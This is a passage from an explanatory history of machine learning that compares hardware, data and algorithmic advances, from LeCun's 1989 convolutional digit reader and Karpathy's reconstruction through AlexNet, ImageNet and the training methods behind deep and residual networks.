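Suppose a 5 × 5 image shows a vertical stroke, with every row reading 0 0 1 0 0, and both rows of a 2 × 2 filter read −1 1. At each position, the layer multiplies the four pixels under the filter by the filter's weights and adds the products. The sum is 2 where the stroke lies under the filter's right column, −2 where it lies under the left column, and 0 everywhere else. The filter fits into the image at 4 × 4 positions, so the sums form a 4 × 4 grid, called the feature map, in which every row reads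 0 2 −2 0. The layer then replaces negative numbers with zero, which leaves 0 2 0 0 in every row, and the 2s mark the left edge of the stroke.

Pooling then shrinks the feature map. Max pooling keeps only the largest number in each 2 × 2 block, which here leaves a 2 × 2 grid with 2 0 in both rows. If the stroke moves one pixel to the left, the rows of the feature map change to 2 0 0 0, but the pooled grid stays the same. If it moves one pixel to the right, the pooled rows change to 0 2. Pooling therefore makes the network less sensitive to small shifts, but not completely insensitive.

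The filter has four weights and uses each 16 times, which takes 64 multiplications. A fully connected layer from the same 25 pixels to 16 units would have 400 weights and need 400 multiplications. Weight sharing cuts the number of weights a hundredfold but the number of multiplications only about sixfold. In a real network, training sets the filter's weights, and each layer has many filters. Later layers apply their filters to the feature maps of earlier ones, so they can detect combinations of edges such as corners.

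In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima built the Neocognitron, a network that alternated feature detection with pooling. He based it on David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's findings about the visual cortex of cats, where some cells respond to an edge in one place and others respond to it anywhere in a small area. The Neocognitron could recognise handwritten characters, but it learned its features without being told the right answers. Yann LeCun's group at AT&T Bell Laboratories trained a similar design with backpropagation.

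### The digit readers of 1989

In *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989), LeCun, Boser and colleagues trained a network on 7,291 digits from US mail and tested it on another 2,007, each scaled to 16 × 16 pixels. The network had about 1,000 units and 9,760 weights. It shrank the image by moving its filters two pixels at a time and had no pooling layers. After 23 passes through the training set, which took three days on a Sun-4/260 workstation, it misread 5% of the test digits. According to a summary from Harvey Mudd College, the error fell to about 1% if the network could reject the 12% of digits it classified with the lowest confidence.

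Running the network once takes about 64,000 multiply-and-add steps, because it uses each filter weight many times. Each step requires six operations for the forward and backward passes together, so the whole training run took about 64 billion operations. The workstation therefore performed about 250,000 useful operations per second.

The group's next version had pooling layers, which averaged each block instead of taking its maximum. Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989) made it by pruning the earlier design to 2,578 weights, as they describe in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*. Its error was 3.4% on a test set that also contained printed digits. All the mistakes were on handwritten digits, so the error on those was about 4.6%, slightly better than before with about a quarter of the weights. The group wanted as few adjustable weights as possible because a network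 with many weights and few examples tends to overfit, fitting the training examples but doing badly on new ones. At this stage, a shortage of data was as good a reason to keep networks small as a shortage of computing power.

The finished network ran on a commercial signal-processing chip with a peak speed of 12.5 million multiply-and-add steps per second. Attached to a camera, the system read 10 to 12 digits per second.

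### Karpathy's re-run of the 1989 network

In March 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a reconstruction of the 1989 experiment, which Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023) adapted as a teaching exercise. Training took about 90 seconds on the processor of a MacBook Air, roughly 3,000 times faster than on the original Sun workstation. A data-centre GPU was slower than the laptop because the network was tiny and learned from one image at a time, which left most of the GPU idle. Karpathy thought processing all the images together would make training another 100 times faster.

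The reconstruction made 82 mistakes on 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 in 1989. That difference doesn't measure progress, because the original images are lost and Karpathy had to use digits from MNIST, a later collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test digits, which he shrank to 16 × 16 pixels. He also had to guess the starting weights and some of the connections. Progress is better measured by comparing the reconstruction with his later runs, which kept the network the same size.

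| Training examples | Methods | Mistakes on 2,007 test digits |
|---|---|---|
| 7,291 | roughly those of 1989 | 82 |
| 7,291 | a newer error measure, which treats the outputs as probabilities | 87 |
| 7,291 | also a separate, adaptive step size for each weight | 72 |
| 7,291 | also random shifts of the images by up to one pixel | 43 |
| 7,291 | also dropout and rectified units | 32 |
| 50,000 | roughly those of 1989 | 54 |
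| 50,000 | all the newer methods | 24 |

Dropout switches off a random selection of units for each training example, so the network can't depend too heavily on any one. A rectified unit replaces negative sums with zero, whereas the 1989 network used tanh. Karpathy found that changing the units alone made little difference, and credited most of the last improvement to dropout. Dropout and shifting the images both reduce overfitting, and together they account for 40 of the 50 mistakes the newer methods removed.

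These methods would have been usable in 1989. Training would have taken almost four times as long, about 12 days on the Sun instead of three, but the finished network would have read digits just as fast. Finding the methods would have been much harder than using them, because each attempt would have taken LeCun's group several days, while Karpathy could test an idea in a few minutes.

More data also reduced mistakes, but it required more computing. Training on 50,000 examples for 100 passes takes 30 times the arithmetic of the original run, or about three months on the Sun workstation. The gains from data and methods overlap. The newer methods alone removed 50 mistakes and the extra data alone removed 28, but together they removed only 58. This makes sense because shifted images are a substitute for extra data, and dropout reduces the harm from having too little data. In the SAT experiments,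 by contrast, new hardware and new software together gained much more than the sum of their separate gains.

At the 1989 network's original size, faster hardware alone only shortened training. Karpathy found that extra passes over the data with the original methods did not help much. He did not train a larger network, but he expected further gains to require one, and concluded that a time traveller to 1989 would eventually need a more powerful computer to make progress.

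The individual numbers are less certain than the overall pattern. He ran few repeats, and he judged each change by its effect on the test digits, which probably makes the final results look a little better than they are. The difference between 32 and 24 mistakes could easily be chance, but the drop from 82 to 32 is too large for that.

### Larger networks on graphics processors, 2010 to 2012

Dan Cireşan, Meier and colleagues in Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland had already tested larger networks on handwritten digits. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), they trained fully connected networks, without convolution, on MNIST. They used ordinary backpropagation and tanh units, much as a researcher might have done in the 1980s, but trained the networks on a GPU.

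Their error rate fell as the networks grew, from 0.49% with 1.3 million weights to 0.46% with 3.3 million, 0.41% with 6.7 million and 0.35% with 12.1 million. A network with nine narrower layers and 8.9 million weights was an exception, at 0.44%. The largest network took 114.5 hours to train on a GPU. The GPU ran backpropagation about 40 times faster than an ordinary processor, which would have needed around six months for the same run.

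The best earlier results, error rates of 0.39% and 0.40%, had come from convolutional networks. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that hardware progress "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". But their network made 35 mistakes on 10,000 digits, compared with 39 for the previous best, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The result is better evidence that a plain method could match more complicated ones than that it could beat them.

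They also relied on a newer technique for getting more out of the training data. Before every pass, the program rotated, stretched and bent the digits, partly by using elastic distortions that Patrice Simard and colleagues had introduced in 2003 to imitate the unsteadiness of a hand. The network therefore rarely trained on the same image twice, and Cireşan and colleagues gave this as the reason why 12 million weights did not overfit 60,000 digits. The distortions made it worthwhile to train a network of this size for hundreds of passes, which the GPU had made practical.

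The group then moved to convolutional networks with max pooling. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011), in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, reported GPU code that ran 10 to 60 times faster than a version for ordinary processors, with the largest speed-ups for the largest networks. Their tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, compared the benefits of more varied data and a wider network. Shifting the images randomly by up to 5% lowered the error from 28.9% to 20.3% and lengthened each training pass from 93 to 111 seconds. Tripling the number of feature maps then lowered the error to 19.5%, but each pass took 532 seconds. Quadrupling it gave no further improvement.

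In *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2012), Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber averaged the outputs of many convolutional networks. On MNIST, 35 networks had an average error of 0.44% individually and 0.23% when combined, close to the human rate of about 0.2%. On CIFAR-10, eight combined networks had an error of 11.2%, compared with the previous best of 18.5%. An earlier combination won a traffic-sign contest in 2011 with an error of 0.56%. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), Schmidhuber's history of the field, gives the human error on the same signs as 1.19% and calls the winning entry's performance the first superhuman result in a controlled visual contest.

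In their 2012 paper, Cireşan and colleagues estimated that ordinary computers were more than 60,000 times faster than in the early 1990s, and that carefully written GPU code added a factor of 50 to 100. Multiplied together, these give a speedup of at least three to six million times. Hsu (2025), a curator at the Computer History Museum, writes in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* that the group won four image-recognition contests in 2011 but failed to change the field of computer vision, because its datasets were small.

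### What ImageNet supplied

Fei-Fei Li began planning ImageNet in 2006 and later led the project at Stanford. She wanted pictures for every noun in English, which went against the conventional wisdom of the time. Her group collected images from the web and organised them with WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. Labelling the images was far too much work for a laboratory, so the group paid people to do it through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Hsu dates the completed collection to 2009 and describes it as several orders of magnitude larger than any earlier image dataset. It later grew to more than 15 million images in about 22,000 categories.

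The annual ImageNet contest, which started in 2010, used 1,000 of the dataset's categories, with about 1.2 million images for training, 50,000 for validation and 150,000 for testing. Standard collections such as CIFAR-10 had tens of thousands of images. Size mattered because a large network needs many examples to avoid overfitting, and photographs of real objects vary much more than digits do. The contest also gave every team the same test, so the value of a new method was easy to see.

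A team in the 1990s had neither the data nor the machines for this experiment. The web was new, and Mechanical Turk did not open until 2005. OpenAI estimates that training AlexNet took about seven million times as much arithmetic as training the 1989 digit reader. At the speed the Sun workstation achieved, it would have taken about 60,000 years. If speeds grew tenfold every four years, a machine from 1999 would have needed nearly 200 years. Spreading the work over many computers would not have easily solved the problem, because they would have spent much of their time waiting for data from one another. Cireşan's group still gave this as a reason for using GPUs in 2010.

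An ordinary processor was still too slow to train AlexNet in 2012. Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* puts the training time on one at well over a month. By its figures, each of AlexNet's two GPUs had about eight times such a processor's peak speed, which would imply about three months. Cireşan's group measured a 60-fold GPU speed-up for large networks, which would imply almost two years.

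### Inside AlexNet

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described a network with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. It took 224 × 224 pixel colour images and gave a probability for each of the 1,000 categories. It had 650,000 units and 60 million weights, about 6,000 times as many weights as the 1989 digit reader. The convolutional layers held about 4% of the weights but accounted for roughly 90% of the arithmetic.

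The network was too large for the 3 gigabytes of memory on one GPU, so Krizhevsky put half the filters on each of two GPUs, which exchanged results only at certain layers.

On the 2012 contest images, a single AlexNet had an error rate of 18.2% with five guesses per image. Averaging five networks reduced this to 16.4%. The winning 15.3% came from seven networks, two of which had first trained on the full ImageNet collection of 15 million images. The runner-up, which combined several conventional classifiers based on hand-designed image features, had an error rate of 26.2%. A single AlexNet without the extra training data would therefore still have won by eight points.

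Krizhevsky and colleagues measured several of the components, mostly on the 2010 contest images. On those images, one network had an error of 17.0% with five guesses and 37.5% with one, compared with 25.7% and 45.7% for the best earlier results.

| Component | Reduction in five-guess error | Reduction in one-guess error |
|---|---|---|
| Second GPU, used for more filters | 1.2 points | 1.7 points |
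| Response normalisation, which damps a unit when others at the same position are very active | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Overlapping pooling blocks | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Averaging over ten crops of each test image | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Random colour changes during training | not given | over 1 |
| Any one of the middle convolutional layers | not given | about 2 |

The figure for the second GPU probably understates the value of a larger network. The smaller version had half as many filters in the first four convolutional layers, but Krizhevsky left the fifth at full size to keep the total number of weights about the same. Even so, that version would have had an error of about 18.2% on the 2010 images, more than seven percentage points lower than the best earlier result, so Krizhevsky could have won the contest with one GPU.

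Krizhevsky and colleagues gave no figures for how the components they considered most important affected ImageNet error. They listed rectified units first. In a test on CIFAR-10, a four-layer network reached 25% training error six times faster with rectified units than with tanh units. If the ratio were the same for AlexNet, each training run with tanh units would have taken a month or more. Rectified units thus mainly saved compute. If GPU price-performance doubles every two and a half years, a sixfold speedup is equivalent to about six and a half years of progress.

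Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps, but without it the network overfitted substantially. The network also overfitted substantially without random crops and mirror images, which multiplied the number of possible training images by 2,048. These added almost no training time, because the CPU prepared each batch while the graphics processors trained on the previous one.

### A year of engineering

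The Computer History Museum published AlexNet's source code in March 2025, after five years of negotiation with Google, which had bought the company of Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, the researchers behind it. Jikguard's *AlexNet, the AI model that started it all, released in source code* (2025) describes a folder of only about 200 kilobytes, written in Python, C++ and Nvidia's CUDA. Much of the work in it went into keeping the hardware busy. The three researchers' 2012 presentation describes how the GPUs trained on one batch of images while the computer copied the next batch to GPU memory, the main processor cropped and altered a third, and the program loaded a fourth from disk. Storing the images compressed reduced the disk space they needed to 27 gigabytes.

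Krizhevsky already had GPU convolution routines, available on a University of Toronto page, that he had updated in May 2010. He had also written cuda-convnet, a program that trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, he extended it to several GPUs, then spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house. In a summary for the museum, Hinton said that Ilya Sutskever thought they should do the project and Krizhevsky made it work.

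This year of tuning also depended on computing power. One computer can complete about 65 full runs in a year if each takes five or six days, but only four if each takes three months.

### An old design at scale, or new training methods?

Several people close to the work have emphasised scale. LeCun (2019) wrote in *Deep Learning Hardware* that the available hardware and software had greatly influenced progress in neural networks. Krizhevsky and colleagues expected to improve their results simply by "waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available". But they also wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks using tanh units, and that without the random crops they would have had to use much smaller networks.

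Cireşan's networks are the best evidence on whether these methods were indispensable, because they used tanh units and no dropout. They won contests with small images and also did well on a large dataset of Chinese characters. It had about 939,000 training images, almost as many as the ImageNet contest, and more classes (3,755). One network had an error rate of 6.5% on it, compared with 10.0% for the best earlier method. But the characters were 48 × 48 pixels and had no backgrounds or changes of lighting, so the task was much easier than recognising objects in photographs.

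A similar network might well have won the 2012 ImageNet contest, given AlexNet's lead of eight points, though each training run would have taken longer. It would have needed some protection against overfitting, such as training on distorted images. Initialisation methods and residual connections became important for deeper networks but mattered little at AlexNet's eight layers.

Either better algorithms or more computing power could have improved on the 1989 digit reader, and the algorithms could have done so on the hardware of the time. In Karpathy's reconstruction, newer methods removed 60% of the mistakes and would have run on the original Sun workstation in 12 days. To benefit from newer hardware, the older methods needed a larger network and distorted images, as in Cireşan's 2010 experiment.

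AlexNet was mainly an advance in compute and data. No change of method known in 2012 would have made it practical to train the network on a 1990s workstation, and the 60,000-year estimate already includes the speedup from rectified units. The ablations, though incomplete, support the same conclusion. No component with a reported effect on top-five error reduced it by more than 1.3 percentage points, while AlexNet's error was 8.7 points lower than the best earlier result on the same images. Krizhevsky and colleagues gave no error rate for a network with tanh units, no dropout and no random crops, which would have shown how much the new methods contributed together.

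AlexNet came 23 years after the 1989 network, but only about three years after ImageNet was completed. Cireşan's group found that its program ran two to three times faster on a GPU released in 2010 than on one from the previous generation. Training AlexNet on two of the older GPUs would have taken roughly two to three weeks, assuming the network could fit in their smaller memory. A team with Krizhevsky's skill could perhaps have got a similar result a year or two earlier, but probably not before 2009.

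## Training networks with many layers, 2006 to 2015

In the early 2000s, researchers commonly believed that backpropagation from random starting weights failed in networks with more than two or three hidden layers, the layers between input and output. Few would have expected AlexNet's eight layers to train ten years before it appeared. Martens (2010) summarized the experience behind this belief in *Deep Learning via Hessian-free Optimization*: learning slowed as layers were added, until it almost stopped while the network still did badly on its training examples. The usual explanation was the vanishing gradient, which affects a network with many layers in the same way as a recurrent network reading a long sequence.

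Some networks with several layers had been trained successfully before 2006. Convolutional networks had worked since 1989, and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, describes a much older method for training deep networks, which Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa published in Ukraine in 1965. A 1971 paper described a network of eight layers. The method added one layer at a time, fitted it by regression and removed the units that did not help on separate data, without ever sending an error signal through all the layers.

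### Pretraining one layer at a time

Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, also trained one layer at a time, but without using labels. The input image and the first hidden layer form a restricted Boltzmann machine, a two-layer network whose connections work in both directions. The training program shows it an image v, and each hidden unit switches on or off at random, with a probability that depends on its weighted sum. The program then runs the connections backwards to get a reconstructed image v′, and forwards again to get new hidden states h′. It changes the weight between pixel i and hidden unit j by

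η × (v_i h_j − v′_i h′_j)

averaged over a batch of images. The rule strengthens connections between units that are active together for real images and weakens those between units that are active together for reconstructions. Each change depends only on the two units that the weight connects, so no error signal has to survive a trip through many layers.

After training the first layer, the program freezes its weights and uses its outputs as the data for the second, then repeats this for each further layer. With an exact but slow version of the rule, Hinton and colleagues could guarantee that adding a layer never reduces a lower bound on the probability the model assigns to the training data. The fast rule lacks this guarantee but worked well in practice.

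They tested the method on MNIST, using three hidden layers and 1.7 million weights. Training each layer took a few hours on a 3 GHz processor, and the network then misread 2.49% of the test digits. Adjusting all the layers together reduced the error to 1.25% but increased the total training time to about a week. The best ordinary networks with one or two hidden layers, also without any built-in knowledge of image layout, had errors of 1.51% and 1.53%. The difference was at least 26 digits in 10,000, some of which could be due to chance. The result mattered more for showing that a deep network could be trained well at all than for the gain in accuracy.

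Researchers soon simplified the method. In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton describe a version in which each layer learns to encode its input so that the input can be reconstructed from the code. Backpropagation with labelled data then adjusts the whole network. They say pretraining has two benefits: it gives backpropagation better starting weights, and it teaches the network useful features from unlabelled data, which reduces overfitting when labels are scarce. Between 2010 and 2013, researchers found ways to get the first benefit with much less computation. The second matters less when there are plenty of labels, so pretraining soon fell out of use for tasks such as ImageNet.

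### Better starting weights

In *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, Glorot and Bengio (2010) monitored the units inside deep networks to see where training went wrong. With logistic units, whose outputs run from 0 to 1, the last hidden layer got stuck almost immediately. They attribute this to the layer's outputs being useless at first, so that training pushes them towards 0. The logistic curve is nearly flat there, so almost no error signal reaches the layers below. A network with four hidden layers began to recover after about 100 passes, but one with five never did. Tanh units avoid this particular problem because tanh is steepest where its output is 0.

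The starting weights caused a second problem. Suppose each unit in a layer has n inputs and independent random weights with variance Var(W). While the units operate near the middle of the tanh curve, which is almost straight, the layer multiplies the signal's variance by n × Var(W). The usual practice was to draw each weight uniformly from between −1/√n and 1/√n, which gives a variance of 1/(3n), so each layer cut the signal's variance to a third. After five layers, the variance is 1/243 of its original value, and the signal's typical size, the square root of the variance, is about a sixteenth of what it was. The error signal shrinks in the same way as it passes back through the layers.

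To keep the forward signal constant, Var(W) has to equal 1 divided by the number of inputs. To keep the backward signal constant, it has to equal 1 divided by the number of outputs. Glorot and Bengio chose a compromise:

Var(W) = 2 / (inputs + outputs)

In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this changes the range of the starting weights from ±0.032 to ±0.055. It needs no extra computing. The table gives test errors for networks with up to five hidden layers of 1,000 units.

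| Units and starting weights | Drawn shapes | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Small ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, usual weights | 82.61% | 2.21% | 57.28% | 70.66% |
| Tanh, usual weights | 27.15% | 1.76% | 55.9% | 70.58% |
| Tanh, scaled weights | 15.60% | 1.64% | 52.92% | 68.57% |

The gain was largest on the drawn shapes. The program generated new training images of these shapes without limit, so overfitting can't explain the failures there, and the problem must have been in the training itself. On photographs the gain was only two to three points, and error rates stayed high because these networks were fully connected.

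### Rectified units in place of pretraining

A rectified unit has a slope of exactly 1 when its sum is positive and 0 when the sum is negative. Active units therefore pass the error signal through without weakening it, and inactive units block it completely. In *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) tested whether this blocking was a drawback by comparing rectified units with a smooth version whose slope never reaches zero. Without pretraining, the smooth version did worse on all four of their image collections.

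The researchers also trained every type of network with and without pretraining, which shows how much of pretraining's benefit could be gained by changing the type of unit instead. The datasets included 82 million distorted characters and 233,000 pairs of photographs of toys.

| Units | Pretraining | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Characters | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh | no | 1.57% | 52.62% | 36.46% | 19.29% |
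| Tanh | yes | 1.16% | 50.79% | 35.89% | 17.66% |
| Rectified | no | 1.43% | 50.86% | 32.64% | 16.40% |
| Rectified | yes | 1.20% | 49.96% | 32.86% | 16.46% |

On CIFAR-10, pretraining a tanh network lowered its error by 1.83 percentage points, and switching to rectified units without pretraining lowered it by 1.76. Switching helped more than pretraining on the toy images, where it lowered error by 2.9 points compared with 1.6, and on the character images, where it lowered error by over six times as much. On MNIST, switching lowered error only about a third as much as pretraining did. Adding pretraining to a rectified network made no real difference on the two largest datasets.

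Pretraining was still valuable when labels were scarce. Glorot and colleagues used 10,000 labelled and 300,000 unlabelled restaurant reviews to predict customers' star ratings. A three-layer rectified network had a typical error of 0.746 stars with pretraining and at least 0.833 without it. Bengio and colleagues note that pretraining later became very important in language processing, where unlabelled text is abundant.

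### Better use of the gradient

Martens kept the old logistic units but trained the networks with Hessian-free optimisation, the curvature-based method that he and Sutskever later applied to recurrent networks. A full table of curvatures for 1.7 million weights would have about 3 trillion entries. The method avoids building this table by calculating only its effect on one direction at a time. On autoencoders, networks that compress an input and reconstruct it, Martens got lower errors from random starting weights than earlier researchers had with pretraining. These networks had 7 to 11 layers and were among the deepest in the literature.

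Sutskever, Martens and colleagues (2013), in *On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning*, then got similar results with a method from 1964. Momentum adds up past gradients in a running velocity v and uses that to change the weight:

v ← μ × v − η × ∂E/∂w

w ← w + v

If the gradient keeps pointing the same way, the steps grow to 1/(1 − μ) times their normal size, which is 10 times for μ = 0.9 and 100 times for μ = 0.99. If it keeps changing sign, the steps mostly cancel. The group raised μ gradually from 0.5. They also tried a 1983 variant by Yurii Nesterov, which computes the gradient after the momentum step and so corrects overshooting sooner. The table gives the squared error on the training data for three autoencoder tasks.

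| Training method | Curves | Digits | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, no momentum | 0.48 | 2.1 | 36.4 |
| Nesterov momentum, μ up to 0.9 | 0.16 | 1.0 | 14.2 |
| Nesterov momentum, best μ for each task | 0.074 | 0.73 | 7.7 |
| Hessian-free, as Martens reported in 2010 | 0.11 | 1.40 | 12.0 |
| Hessian-free, improved in 2013 | 0.058 | 0.69 | 7.5 |

The first three rows all used 750,000 updates on batches of 200 examples, so momentum reduced the error three- to sixfold with practically the same compute. The 2010 figures aren't directly comparable, because Martens also penalised large weights. But momentum could not train networks with bad starting weights, and Sutskever and colleagues concluded that such weights were the likely reason for earlier failures with deep networks.

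They also suggested why researchers had overlooked momentum, a method almost fifty years old. Theory and benchmarks had concentrated on the last phase of training, when the weights are already close to a solution and noise in the gradient cancels most of momentum's advantage. Deep networks spend much more of their training in the earlier phase.

### Hinton's explanation, and speech recognition

In later talks, Hinton gave four reasons why backpropagation had disappointed people in the 1980s: the labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, the computers were millions of times too slow, the starting weights were badly chosen, and researchers used the wrong non-linearity (the function each unit applies to its sum). The experiments of 2010 to 2013 support the last two reasons, since changing either the starting weights or the non-linearity helped with the data and compute held fixed.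 But they don't show that a better-trained network would have beaten other methods on a task people cared about. Beating them also took data and compute, as the work on speech recognition showed.

Speech recognisers contain an acoustic model, which estimates the sound being spoken at each moment. According to Bengio and colleagues, Tony Robinson and a group under Nelson Morgan had already shown that neural networks could compete with the best acoustic models if they had enough processing power. But this required special hardware, and the standard statistical method stayed dominant. In 2009 two graduate students used Nvidia GPUs to train deep, pretrained networks that slightly beat the best earlier result on the TIMIT recordings. In 2010 essentially the same network beat the best large-vocabulary systems. The error rate on telephone conversations fell from about 24% to 16% in 2011, and by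 2012 Google was using a deep network for voice search on Android phones.

Researchers at first credited pretraining for these results. Later experiments found that networks with random starting weights did equally well when trained on enough labelled speech. The approach also predated the GPUs by many years, so faster hardware and more data probably account for most of the jump in 2011. Pretraining may still have persuaded people to try deep networks again.

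### Keeping signals in range during training

Scaled starting weights give each layer's signals a sensible size, but only at the beginning. As training changes the weights, the signals can drift. In 2015 Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google introduced batch normalisation, which corrects the drift at every training step. For each unit, or each filter in a convolutional network, the program takes the sums s for all the images in the current batch and calculates

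γ × (s − mean) / (standard deviation) + β

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the batch. Training sets γ and β along with the other weights, so a layer can still learn a different scale if that works better. Ioffe and Szegedy reported that an image network reached the same accuracy with a fourteenth of the training steps. That is a large saving in compute, since the extra arithmetic per step is small.

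By then the best ImageNet networks had around 20 layers. Scaled weights and batch normalisation allowed even deeper networks to start learning, which revealed another obstacle.

### The 34-layer experiment

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes two convolutional networks, with 18 and 34 layers, trained on the ImageNet photographs. Both had batch normalisation and well-scaled starting weights. The 34-layer network did twice as much arithmetic per image but had a higher error. The researchers then trained both again with residual connections, which add the input of each pair of layers to that pair's output.

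| Layers | Multiply-and-add steps per image | One-guess error, plain | One-guess error, residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1.8 billion | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 3.6 billion | 28.54% | 25.03% |

The plain 34-layer network also had a higher error than the 18-layer one on the training images throughout training, so overfitting can't be the cause. The result is odd because a 34-layer network can do anything an 18-layer one can. It could copy the 18 layers and use the other 16 to pass their input along unchanged, but gradient descent didn't find this solution.

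Vanishing gradients were an unlikely cause, since He and colleagues checked that the error signals stayed a reasonable size as they passed backward through the network. The deeper network was still worse after three times as many training steps. They suspected that very deep plain networks learn exponentially slowly, but left the cause to future research.

A residual connection changes what the layers have to learn. If x is the input to a pair of layers and F(x) is what the two layers compute, the output is

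y = F(x) + x

When the best output of a pair of layers is the same as its input, a plain network has to learn to reproduce that input through two sets of weights and a non-linearity. A residual network adds the input to the pair's output, so it only has to push the weights towards zero. If the best output is close to the input, the layers need to learn only the small difference. The connection that carries the input forward has no weights of its own and requires only one extra addition per number, so the plain and residual 34-layer networks are almost identical in size and compute.

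The pattern also appeared on CIFAR-10. The error of residual networks fell steadily from 8.75% with 20 layers to 6.43% with 110, whereas a plain network with 110 layers had an error above 60%. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) repeated the comparison with simplified networks, averaging over ten random starts. Going from 32 to 44 layers multiplied the training error by about 3.5 in plain networks and by 1.5 in residual ones, so residual connections reduced the problem in these simplified networks but did not remove it.

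With enough layers, the amount of training data became the limit instead. A residual network with 1,202 layers had an error below 0.1% on the CIFAR-10 training images, but its test error was 7.93%, worse than that of a 110-layer residual network. Kaiming He and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, since the network had 19.4 million weights but was trained on only 50,000 images.

Highway networks, which Rupesh Srivastava, Klaus Greff and Schmidhuber had published a few months earlier, also let a layer's input bypass the layer, but a gate with its own weights controls how much gets through, much like the forget gate of an LSTM. Schmidhuber regards the residual network as a version of the highway network. Like the 1997 LSTM cell, both add to old content instead of recomputing it. But removing the gate made the network simpler. On CIFAR-10, a 32-layer residual network with 0.46 million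 weights had an error of 7.51%, about the same as the best highway network, which had 2.3 million. Highway networks had also not shown any gains from going beyond 100 layers.

### More layers with less arithmetic

VGG, a family of plain networks from Oxford, was among the best entries in the 2014 ImageNet contest. Its 16-layer version needed 15.3 billion multiply-and-add steps per image, and its 19-layer version needed 19.6 billion. The 152-layer network built by Kaiming He and colleagues needed only 11.3 billion.

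| Network | Steps per image | One-guess error | Five-guess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, 16 layers | 15.3 billion | 28.07% | 9.33% |
| Plain, 34 layers | 3.6 billion | 28.54% | 10.02% |
| Residual, 34 layers | 3.6 billion | 25.03% | 7.76% |
| Residual, 50 layers | 3.8 billion | 22.85% | 6.71% |
| Residual, 152 layers | 11.3 billion | 21.43% | 5.71% |

Part of this efficiency came from design choices other than residual connections. The plain 34-layer network came close to VGG's accuracy with less than a quarter of the arithmetic, because it had fewer filters per layer and no large fully connected layers at the end. The networks with 50 or more layers also used a three-layer block that requires less computation. Its first layer reduces the number of feature maps, for example from 256 to 64, the second does the computationally intensive filtering on the smaller set, and the third restores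 the original number.

Training the 152-layer network still took a lot of compute. If it ran for the full 600,000 batches of 256 images, it used about 10^19 operations, 22 times as many as AlexNet. That would have taken about four months on Krizhevsky's two GPUs, if the network had fitted in their memory. A combination of six residual networks won the 2015 contest with an error of 3.57%.

### Which fixes lasted

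Residual connections have lasted best and are a standard part of the Transformer. In 2021 Ross Wightman, Hugo Touvron and Hervé Jégou retrained the original 50-layer residual network with newer methods and got a one-guess error of 19.6%, about three points lower than in 2015. Their best method used 600 passes through the data, around five times as many as the original, so part of the gain came from extra compute.

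Normalisation seems easier to replace. Transformers generally use a different form that does not depend on the batch, and in 2025 a group including He and LeCun replaced that with a simple tanh-like function of each number. Their Transformers did about as well as normalised ones. Signals still have to stay within a reasonable range, but normalisation is not the only way to keep them there.

Later attempts to widen residual connections have supported the original 2015 design. Researchers at ByteDance proposed replacing the single path around each layer with several parallel paths and learning how to mix them. In a paper from the end of 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that unrestricted mixing made large language models unstable to train, because the signal could grow as it passed through many layers. DeepSeek restored stability by restricting the mixing so that it averages the paths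 without amplifying them, which preserves the main property of the original connection.

### Would faster computers have been enough?

The delays were long. Momentum was 49 years old in 2013, and He and colleagues trace scaled starting weights back to a 1998 guide that LeCun co-wrote. Even so, small versions of these experiments did not need the hardware of the 2010s. A digit reader with five hidden layers of 100 units has about 120,000 weights. Training it for 20 passes through MNIST would have taken about two and a half hours on a 1997 machine running 100 million operations per second, so a researcher could have tried scaled weights on a small deep network then. But Glorot and Bengio's own networks, with 1,000 units per layer and 5 million updates, would have taken more than five months each. Training the 56-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 takes about 6 million billion operations, or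 roughly a week on a typical machine from 2005.

Old methods run on new hardware had mixed results with networks of moderate depth. In 2010, Cireşan's group trained a nine-layer tanh network on a GPU with ordinary backpropagation and no pretraining, using plenty of compute and distorted images. The network worked, but it did slightly worse than the group's best network, which had fewer and wider layers.

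A 34-layer network without residual connections had a higher error than a shallower one that used half as much arithmetic per image, and tripling the length of training did not fix this. Adding residual connections lowered the error of the 34-layer network by 3.5 percentage points with the same amount of compute. Very deep networks are the strongest case of a barrier that more computing power did not remove, because the two 34-layer designs differed only in these connections and longer training had also failed.

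At 18 layers, removing the residual connections makes a difference of only 0.06 points. Their value therefore depends on depth, and a researcher who could train only shallow networks had little reason to look for them. Faster hardware made the problem worth solving, but the solution was a new method that added almost no computation.

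## Memory networks, neural Turing machines and attention, 2014 to 2016

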